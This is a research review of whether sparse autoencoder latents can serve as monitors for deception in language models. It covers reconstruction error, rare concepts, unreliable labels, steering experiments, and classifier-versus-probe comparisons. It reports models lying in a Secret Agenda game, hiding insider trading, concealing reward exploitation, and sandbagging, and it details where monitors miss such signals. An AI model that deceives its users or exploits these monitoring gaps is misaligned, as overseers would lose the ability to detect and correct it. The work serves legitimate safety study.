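Large errors matter more if the model uses what they contain, and an early test suggested that it does. Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random moves did.

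Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that random directions were the wrong comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to changes in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two others, which were either real activations or artificial ones with matching statistics. With this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusually disruptive.

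Engels and colleagues say Gurnee's effect disappears under the new baseline, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious. They found that the new baseline came closer to the SAE errors on average and nearly matched them at layer 6, but the results varied considerably between layers, and they couldn't explain why.

Their reply removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors could still hide concepts from a monitor. If activations are sums of concept directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real concepts. An error that disturbs the model as much as such a mixture could well contain real concepts too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that latents leave something out. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect the model's output, but activations assembled from SAE latents lacked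 this stability.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* provides more direct evidence from a grammar task, using Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with a plural verb such as "go", because the subject is "girls". The researchers kept the latents but replaced the reconstruction errors at the last word with their average over the dataset, in every layer except the last two. On a scale where the intact model scores 1, performance fell to 0.13.

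Restoring the 25 most important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values then brought the score back up to about 0.75–0.85. The errors in earlier layers had therefore helped the model compute information that latents could represent later. So a concept hidden from a monitor in the error at one layer might be visible in the latents a few layers later.

A reader objected that removing the errors might have given later layers an unnatural input they couldn't process. The researchers replied that inserting errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form. An unnatural input alone wouldn't explain that, so the errors seem to carry information about the sentence they came from. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection but noted that both explanations could be partly right.

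### Concepts too rare for a latent

Absent features are the part of the error that a wider dictionary could recover, but the dictionary might have to be enormous. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Training gives latents to the concepts that reduce the loss most, and common concepts usually win. Suppose a concept occurs on a share p of tokens with strength s, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else. Under the loss given earlier, a latent of its own lowers the average loss by

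p(s − λ/2)²

provided that s is greater than λ/2. If λ is small, a concept with a strength of 10 that occurs once in a billion tokens is worth about 10⁻⁷. A much fainter pattern with a strength of 1 that occurs once in a million tokens is worth about 10⁻⁶, or ten times as much. A dictionary with limited space would use a latent for the faint pattern first.

The rare concept might also be missing from the SAE's training data. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. If a concept occurs independently on one token in a billion, a sample of this size has a 61% chance of not containing it.

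A dictionary can lack latents for ordinary things the model knows. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recall that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give a similar example from San Francisco, where the dictionary had latents for some neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections.

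Korznikov and colleagues measured the effect of rarity in a variant of the synthetic test with 3,200 known directions, where concepts appeared in anywhere from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. SAEs of four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

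A concept that is rare in an SAE's training text may be common where the monitor operates. For example, an AI agent's lies to its user about a task might occur once per billion tokens in the web text used to train the SAE, but once per 100,000 tokens in a coding assistant's output. If the assistant writes a billion tokens a day, the monitor would process 10,000 such lies daily with a dictionary that may have no latent for them.

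Dorrell found signs of this problem when testing SAEs on data other than the web text they were trained on. On code, the SAEs' errors contained patterns that an optimal dictionary for code would have captured. The clearest cases involved spaces and indentation, which matter much more in code than in prose.

Other evidence suggests that moving from web text to chat is less of a problem. SAEs trained on a base model, which only continues text, tend to work well on the chat model that developers make from it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that this is because fine-tuning repurposes features the base model already has. But good average performance doesn't show that the SAE covers rare concepts. And if fine-tuning has repurposed a latent's direction, a label written for the base model may no longer fit.

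### Dictionaries trained on a narrower subject

Researchers can train an SAE on text where the rare concept is more common, instead of building a dictionary with a billion latents. Muhamed and colleagues started with about 9,200 tokens of text from physics papers. They used this sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web dataset, then continued training a general SAE for Gemma 2B on that text. The specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE trained further on the full web dataset.

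To test whether the specialised SAE covered rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens (words or word pieces) that each latent made the model most likely to write next, then checked how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare tokens, often ones specific to physics, and an SAE specialised for toxic text showed a similar improvement. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that promotes a word doesn't necessarily fire whenever the model represents the concept.

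Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i and N is the number of examples, the new loss is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ))

where a larger t puts more emphasis on the worst cases. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.4, but the new loss with t = 2 is 3.85, so training has a much stronger reason to fix the outlier. The researchers found that this improved recall for rare concepts at some cost in precision. A monitor for dangerous behaviour might accept that trade, within the limits of how many false alarms its operator can review.

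O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on medical text only, using about 195,000 questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size on Gemma 2. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. They also left less linear error, which suggests that they missed fewer concepts. The researchers conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain needs. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a concept that is rare even in medical text could be missing without much effect on these scores.

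Muhamed and colleagues mention detecting deception as a possible use for specialised SAEs, but neither team tested it. Deception would be a harder target than physics or medicine because it isn't a subject with its own vocabulary. A search for text similar to a few lies about company accounts might return mostly text about accounting. Training on the sample can also make the SAE too narrow. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their physics sample, the SAE improved on similar papers but got worse on physics text in another format.

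### Which concepts can stay in the error

An SAE can leave out a concept for reasons other than rarity. Dorrell derived conditions under which a concept can remain in the error of an optimal dictionary because moving it into the latents wouldn't improve the training objective. A real encoder may leave out more than an optimal dictionary would.

Whether a concept remains in the reconstruction error depends partly on its strength. With the loss given earlier, adding a latent cannot help if the error on every activation is shorter than λ/2. A concept weaker than this can therefore remain in the error of an ideal dictionary, however large the dictionary becomes. A stronger concept that occurs in the training text can remain there only if the dictionary has no room for another latent. Raising λ to get a sparser SAE also raises the λ/2 threshold.

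To stay entirely in the reconstruction error, a missing concept must also overlap very little with the existing latents. Suppose the concept has strength s, and its direction has cosine similarity c with that of a latent that fires independently of it. If the latent fires slightly more strongly whenever the concept occurs, the squared error falls at a rate of 2sc, while the sparsity penalty rises at a rate of λ. The concept can therefore stay entirely in the error only if sc is at most λ/2. With λ = 1 and s = 10, c can be at most 0.05. Above that, the unrelated latent starts to fire on the concept, and a classifier could use this activity to detect the concept.

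The situation is different when the missing concept occurs only while a certain latent is active. Dorrell shows that a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. This resembles feature hedging. Similarly, if an SAE had a general "deception" latent but none for forged documents, the deception latent would pick up part of the forgery direction.

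A concept is most likely to stay hidden if it varies widely both when any given latent is active and when that latent is inactive. Deception in general may fit this description, because people and models can lie about almost anything, so no single topic latent is always active when a lie occurs. A particular kind of lie fits less well if the dictionary already has a latent for the broader kind. These are inferences from the theory, which Dorrell did not test on deception.

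### A test on fine-tuning data

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* provides the most direct evidence that a concept can be easier to detect in an SAE's error than in its reconstruction. The concept was membership, or whether developers had used a particular document to fine-tune the model. Membership matters for privacy because an attacker who can detect it may learn that a confidential document was in the training data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, and trained separate detectors on the two parts.

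In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the original activation, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the error. Detectors also performed better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six model families. Differences in activation size, document length or vocabulary did not explain the pattern, and neither did chance, which the researchers checked by shuffling the labels.

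The result shows that discarding the error can remove much of the evidence for a concept, even when a detector can easily learn to use that evidence. The latents still contain some of it, since the reconstruction allowed some detection. The result doesn't show whether the model uses information about membership when it produces an answer. Testing that would require an experiment like the one on plural verbs.

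Membership may also be unusually hard for an SAE to learn. A document's wording need not show whether a model was trained on it, so SAE training does little to favor a latent for membership. Ordinary text often describes lies and betrayals, which gives an SAE more opportunity to learn latents for deception. Membership is more like a deceptive habit that a model acquires during fine-tuning, after researchers have trained the SAE. The dictionary could not have learned whatever was new about the habit, and some of it could remain in the error.

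## Latents labelled "deception" tested on models that lie

Researchers can find latents whose labels mention deception, get a model to lie, and check whether those latents fire. This is a more direct test than the experiments on absorption, splitting, dense latents and reconstruction error, which did not use models that were lying. The meaning of the result depends partly on how the latents got their labels.

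### How a latent gets its label

A language model usually writes a latent's label from the texts that activate it most, and the label's score depends on how well another model can use it to predict the latent's activations.

A high score is evidence of a label's precision on strong activations but not of its recall, because the test seldom includes texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random texts have a 0.5% chance of including one. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron fires on only one of the two years in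 the label.

The researchers tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. The neurons fired on 64% of new texts that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the texts they fired on fitted the labels. A label's score barely predicted how well it did on this test. The study tested neurons rather than SAE latents, but the labelling method is much the same for both.

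*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness in a vision network. When the researchers added inputs that did not belong to a label, a score calculated on top and random examples fell only 49% of the time, compared with 99% when they calculated it on all the examples.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures recall more directly by having a language model write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires. The study tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with high label scores, all but 82 fired on more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those 82 fired on a fifth or fewer. However, the researchers had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled, including those that fired too rarely to provide enough examples, and a "deception" latent could easily be among those excluded. The new texts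 also closely resembled the old ones. If a latent's top examples are betrayals in novels, this test can't show whether it fires when a coding assistant lies about its work.

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as weak evidence if it is supported only by selected examples that activate the latent. They recommend testing such labels on counterexamples and on texts easily mistaken for examples of the concept.

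### The Secret Agenda game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled latents on lies told in an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players secretly belong to opposing teams. The model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it is running for president. It is secretly the Fascist Leader, and its team wins immediately if the others elect it. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. Lying in speeches is forbidden, but nobody enforces this rule, and a new president can pardon liars.

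All 38 models tested lied about their team at least once, as did all six models tested in a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers reported no confidence intervals and called their findings preliminary. A model can also meet the "at least once" criterion while lying infrequently. Grok 3 lied in two of ten trials, and a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. The prompt told models to play ruthlessly to win, so the researchers don't claim that the lying was spontaneous.

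The researchers then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found stayed silent during most of the lies:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The four latents also did not fire on selected transcripts from an earlier study in which an AI stockbroker hid insider trading from its managers.

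The paper doesn't report how often or how strongly these latents fired, or compare their activity with that on truthful answers. Latent 5665 might therefore fire just as much when a player with a secret role tells the truth. An appendix describes latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged". This might mean that they kept appearing in keyword searches, but if it means that they fired, the appendix contradicts the main text.

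### Four explanations for the silence

If the four latents were indeed silent, there are several possible reasons:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A more specific latent fires on these lies and carries the deception direction | Train a deception probe and calculate how much each active latent adds to its score |
| Wrong label | The latent stays silent even on new texts that fit its label | Write such texts and run them through the model |
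| Topic instead of act | The latent fires on honest text about deception, but not on lies that don't mention it | Vary the topic and the honesty of the text separately |
| No latent for the concept | A probe on raw activations detects the lies, but no latent does | Compare probes and latents on the same answers |

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran none of these tests, so their results don't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that searching labels for "deception" is an unreliable way to find a detector. A monitor built from the four silent latents would have missed most of these lies.

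Absorption is possible, and latent 5665 might be the absorbing latent. But the researchers looked only at latents that their keyword search returned, so they would not have found an absorbing latent with a label like "campaign speeches".

It seems unlikely that all four labels are completely wrong, but they could easily be too broad. For example, a latent labelled "deception and manipulation" might fire only on stories about abusive relationships.

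Moustafa and colleagues found that in a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, classifiers using SAE latents detected lies about as well as classifiers using raw activations. This suggests that the latents contain some information about deception. But the classifiers could combine many latents, so the SAE may still lack a single latent for deception.

The topic explanation is plausible because text about lying uses different words from lies themselves. For example, "He betrayed us with his lies" uses words about deception but can be honest, while someone can lie by saying "I am a Liberal", which uses no such words and reads the same when it is true. An SAE's training text includes plenty of writing about liars, but far fewer lies that the surrounding text reveals to be lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) raises a similar concern that probes may learn to recognise text related to deception instead of actual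 deception.

The game's prompt could be used to check this, because it describes a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and repeatedly mentions the law against lying. A latent for the topic of deception should fire on the prompt but not during the model's speech. The paper doesn't report activations for the two separately. If the latents didn't fire on the prompt either, the topic explanation would fail, and it would be more likely that the labels are wrong or too broad.

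All four explanations assume that the model represents its deception at the layer and on the words that the SAE reads. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), an agent's activations before it made a decision predicted whether it would deceive. A monitor that reads activations only on the words of the lie might therefore miss the clearest signal. The paper describes these signals as predictors of behaviour, not direct evidence of deceptive intent.

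The type of lie matters too. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies the model had been told to tell. But at its normal threshold, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model. The missed lies were subtle, so the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken. The Secret Agenda lies fall between instructed and spontaneous lies, because the prompt doesn't order the model to lie but makes lying the obvious way to win.

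### Insider trading and other tests of topic against act

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels and looked at the activations of all latents together. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it executed the trade, found the trade but didn't execute it, or refused. They plotted the latent activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Executed trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both with SAEs for a model with 8 billion parameters and with SAEs for one with 70 billion.

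The latents that differed most between the two groups suggest a simple reason. In the smaller model, they had these labels:

- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
- "Trade execution code patterns"

A response that places an order is likely to contain a quantity and trading code, while a refusal contains neither, so the latents could separate the groups by subject matter without tracking misconduct. The latent labelled "securities market regulation" comes closest to misconduct, but a refusal might well mention regulations too. The researchers ranked latents by the absolute difference between the groups, so the list doesn't show which group activated this latent more.

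The comparison also groups agents that trade on a tip and admit it with agents that trade on one and hide it, so it doesn't separate honesty from lying. To test for misconduct, researchers could have the model place the same order after an illegal tip and after a public announcement. To test for deception, they could compare reports that disclose the tip with reports that conceal it.

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* describes an experiment that comes closer to this. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. For each of 3,573 prompts, the dataset contained one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed it. The author reports that 43 latents differed significantly between the two kinds of response after correcting for the number of latents tested.

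The two latents described in the post seem to track stock phrases. One fires on text like "As an AI language model", and the other on praise such as "That's an excellent question". Both phrases can help dodge a question, but honest answers contain them too. The experiment also fed the responses to the model without the prompts, so it measured how the model processed evasive text, not what happened inside the model as it generated an evasive answer.

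A control with the original Llama model, which had no deceptive training, helps separate the effects of wording from those of training. The difference for the "excellent question" latent was 0.040 in the deceptive model and 0.020 in the original, so wording alone accounts for about half of it. For latent 33404, the difference was 0.017 in the deceptive model and almost zero in the original. Latent 33404 is therefore a better candidate for something that deceptive training introduced, but what it represents isn't explained in the post.

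Other labelled latents have fired during real misconduct, as in the Claude Mythos Preview episodes mentioned earlier. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that these included cover-ups by early versions of the model. The episodes are evidence that such labels can work on actual deception, but they don't establish the latents' recall or false positive rate.

### Why failed steering is a different finding

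DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering more than 100 latents in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. On Goodfire's scale, −1 fully suppresses a latent and +1 maximizes it. Llama kept claiming to be a snail, though it was the leader of the slugs, even when the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool worked on topics.

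There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents together sometimes prevented the lie, but made the model much less coherent.
- Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that sounded like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

The researchers tested steering in a different model from Gemma, where they found the silent latents, so they did not show that any single latent was both silent and ineffective. The two findings also aren't independent in general. Setting an already silent latent to zero changes nothing, so a failed suppression adds no information. If a model that already lies keeps lying when a "deception" latent is turned up, that is equally uninformative, because one would expect the same if the label were right.

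A latent can also steer a model towards a concept without ever firing on that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a toy model with known concepts. In the earlier example, French pushes a single number up and chess pushes it down. A latent that points towards chess never fires on French, because its activation can't be negative, but subtracting its direction pushes the model towards French. Bal found five pairs of concepts in which a latent could strongly steer a concept even though the latent never fired on that concept and removing the latent had no effect. A monitor that relied on such a latent would miss the concept, however well the latent performed in steering tests.

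A latent can also be a useful detector even if steering it does nothing. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a single latent distinguished things the model knew from things it didn't with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering single latents had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew, but removing 200 latents together had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones.

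The strength of the steering may have mattered in the Llama experiment. Anthropic found in an early test that a model's abilities deteriorated sharply outside a moderate range of steering strengths. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) kept to values between −0.6 and 0.6 for this reason. It used Goodfire's latents for Llama 3.3 70B, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. The model scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when latents for deception were suppressed, and 0.20 when they were amplified.

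These latents therefore affect something related to truthfulness, or at least the accuracy of answers. But repeating a misconception isn't the same as lying. The main experiment also had no unsteered model or random latents for comparison, so the gap might come mostly from damage caused by amplifying the latents.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used stronger controls in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, which tested transcoders instead of SAEs on the small model Qwen3-4B. The system prompt gave the model a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, and the researchers counted withholding it as deception. They linked 112 latents to deception. Strongly suppressing the ten that occurred most often made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it.

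The two most connected latents, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the same effect on their own. Suppressing other pairs from the top ten had that effect 45.8% of the time on average. That rate is high for a control, but the researchers had selected the top ten because steering them changed the answer. The comparison is therefore demanding among deception-related latents, but it doesn't show how much disruption arbitrary latents would cause. Amplifying the top ten also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had been hiding it, the opposite of what the latents' labels suggest.

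Lim and colleagues therefore show that some labelled latents can control whether a model keeps a secret. Their best latents concern secrecy, and so does the only Gemma latent that fired reliably in the Secret Agenda game. Both tasks require the model to hide something, so these latents may track confidentiality in general, including honest cases such as a doctor declining to discuss a patient.

None of these experiments repeats the Gemma test with truthful games as a control. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* also shows why steering experiments should count honest answers separately. Raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced both dishonest and honest answers, because more of the model's answers were invalid.

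### Latents that reveal an answer and latents that change it

Even a latent that closely matches a good probe may have little influence on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this by telling Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true. They used an existing probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the SAE's latents once by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's direction w, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in their activation.

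Only two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 latents from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
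| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

An analyst might naturally look for a "deception" latent by comparing decoder directions with a probe. In this experiment, that method picked latents that affected the probe's score much more than the model's answers. The most effective set of 16 latents was chosen using both this comparison and how strongly each latent fired, much like the term fᵢ(x)(w·dᵢ) in the earlier breakdown of a concept's score. These latents had almost as much effect on the answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of them.

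Removing latents did not make the model more honest. When the researchers removed 16 latents that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These latents seem to carry evidence that a statement is true, and removing them biases the model towards "False", whether or not that is correct. They affect the model's answers but do not represent an intention to deceive.

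A monitor needs latents that fire when the model deceives and seldom fire otherwise, whether or not they influence the model's answer. A latent that helps produce every lie may still be a poor detector if it is just as active in honest answers. Steering experiments therefore can't replace measurements of recall and false positives on actual lies, and nobody has reported those measurements for the labelled latents in the Secret Agenda game.

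## Classifiers trained on latents compared with probes on raw activations

When a latent labelled "deception" doesn't activate during a lie, the analyst may have picked the wrong latent. Researchers can avoid this problem by ignoring the latents' labels. They collect examples of a concept, train one classifier on SAE latents and another on raw activations, and test both on the same new examples. If only the raw-activation probe succeeds, the activations contain a signal that the SAE has either lost or spread over more latents than the latent classifier uses.

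### What a gap can show

A third classifier, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, helps tell these two cases apart. This probe is equivalent to a linear classifier on the latents that weights each latent by the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe's direction. With enough training data, a classifier that reads every latent can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction. If a raw-activation probe works but a reconstruction probe doesn't, the missing signal is probably in the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction probe works but a classifier on a few latents doesn't, the signal is spread over other latents, as it would be after absorption or splitting.

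Latents can't contain information that the activations lack, because the encoder computes them from the activations. But a classifier trained on latents can still outperform a linear probe, because each latent applies a threshold, which a linear probe can't do. This is how a latent could separate French from chess in the earlier example.

A probe on raw activations can also fail when the activations contain the signal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations using examples of role-played deception. These probes had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on examples from those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained most of the necessary information, but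 the role-play probes had learned directions that didn't generalize to the other datasets. Comparing latents with raw activations is most informative when the raw-activation probe does well.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2025, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The classifiers had to decide whether a user's prompt showed harmful intent, and a prompt counted as harmful even if it tricked the model into complying. The comparison therefore tested detection of the user's intent, which is visible in the prompt, and not any intent of the model's own.

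The researchers took harmful requests and ordinary instructions from public datasets. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The resulting dataset had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the classifiers had not seen.

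| Classifier | Data like the training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the raw-activation probe, though the best latent sometimes came close |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | Nearly perfect | 0.048 below the raw-activation probe |

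Sparse classifiers did worse than probes on raw activations when tested on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to do better, because a classifier that reads only a few concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The reconstruction result is the most relevant to hidden information. Reading the reconstruction instead of the activation lowered performance by only 0.0018 on new in-distribution data, but by more than 20 times as much on out-of-distribution data. At an AUROC of 0.999, a harmless prompt scores higher than a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs. At 0.951, this happens in about 1 in 20. Someone who tested the SAE only on in-distribution data would have concluded that it lost almost nothing.

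The researchers take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. But the reconstruction may still have contained enough information, and the probe may have learned a direction that worked only on the training data, as the role-play probes for deception did. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution data would help show which explanation is right.

The original SAEs had not learned from real conversations, so the team continued training them on chat data. This closed about half of the gap between latent classifiers and the raw-activation probe. However, it reduced the performance lost by probing the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activations by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped more by concentrating the signal in fewer latents than by recovering signal from the reconstruction error, although the team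 warns that its measurements may be noisy. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues suspect that the latents' poor results have a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse classifier. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely, or lack some of them. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case limiting a classifier to a few latents would not favor the meaningful ones.

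The SAE did help the researchers find accidental patterns in the data. In an early version of the data, one of the most predictive latents seemed to respond to question marks, which were predictive because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and doing so probably improved the raw-activation probe as well.

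### The dispute over what the result means

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even if an SAE found every concept in the model and left nothing out, a classifier on a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, a negative result would count against using interpretability to build such classifiers in general, rather than against SAEs in particular.

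Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that this experiment was only one of several reasons the team had lost confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to use them had failed, known flaws such as absorption had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He would have been satisfied with a latent classifier that came close to the probe, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a basic concept in the model or because the SAE was bad.

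Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat the results for one or 20 latents as proof of lost information. But he limited it to classifiers that use only a few latents, so it doesn't explain why the reconstruction probe, which uses all of them, also did worse. The objection also matters little in practice to an operator whose monitor uses 20 latents, because the monitor misses the same prompts whether or not Marks is right.

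A reader in the discussion that Marks joined suggested that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, which overlaps almost completely with the dataset's definition. A latent could track the model's concept accurately and still predict the dataset's labels less well than a probe does. The reader proposed testing this by using latents to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

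Marks would consider it a fairer test to let people choose or exclude latents by their meaning. Yoo and Skapars tried something similar with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A language model described 100 of these directions and rated how well each was likely to generalise. Restricting a deception probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

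### Scarce examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar text

Harmful intent might have been an unrepresentative task, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with raw activations on 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. They imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of classifier and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then asked whether adding latent classifiers to the options would improve the practitioner's results on new data.

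With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would pick a latent classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, or by making one class as rare as 5%. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in either case. The researchers also mislabeled up to half of the training examples and compared one latent classifier directly with a raw-activation probe. The latents did not help on average in that test either.

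Raw-activation probes also generally did better on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of it, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. An analyst who tested the latent only in English would have missed this failure.

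To test whether irrelevant latents caused the classifiers' drop in AUROC on unfamiliar data, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped the less relevant ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on that data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen. The main problem seemed to be that relevant latents, like the one for "living room", did not generalise.

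The study also found one case where a latent did better than a raw-activation probe. The latent, which seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. The probe was trained on the faulty labels and was less accurate than the latent on the mislabelled examples. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so labelling errors can't distort them.

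Changing the SAE is unlikely to remove the gap. Classifiers did better with denser SAEs, but dictionary size made little difference. In a comparison of eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Reading one token or a whole passage

Some of the better results for latents arise because the classifier uses more of the text than the probe does. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage (max-pooling). Classifiers trained on these values beat a linear probe on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and hallucinated answers.

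The two classifiers used different inputs and different numbers of tokens. Max-pooling suits latents because a high value usually has a meaning, such as "violence appears here". It made raw-activation probes worse because the individual numbers in an activation usually have no such meaning. An attention probe is a fairer comparison because it learns which tokens to use.

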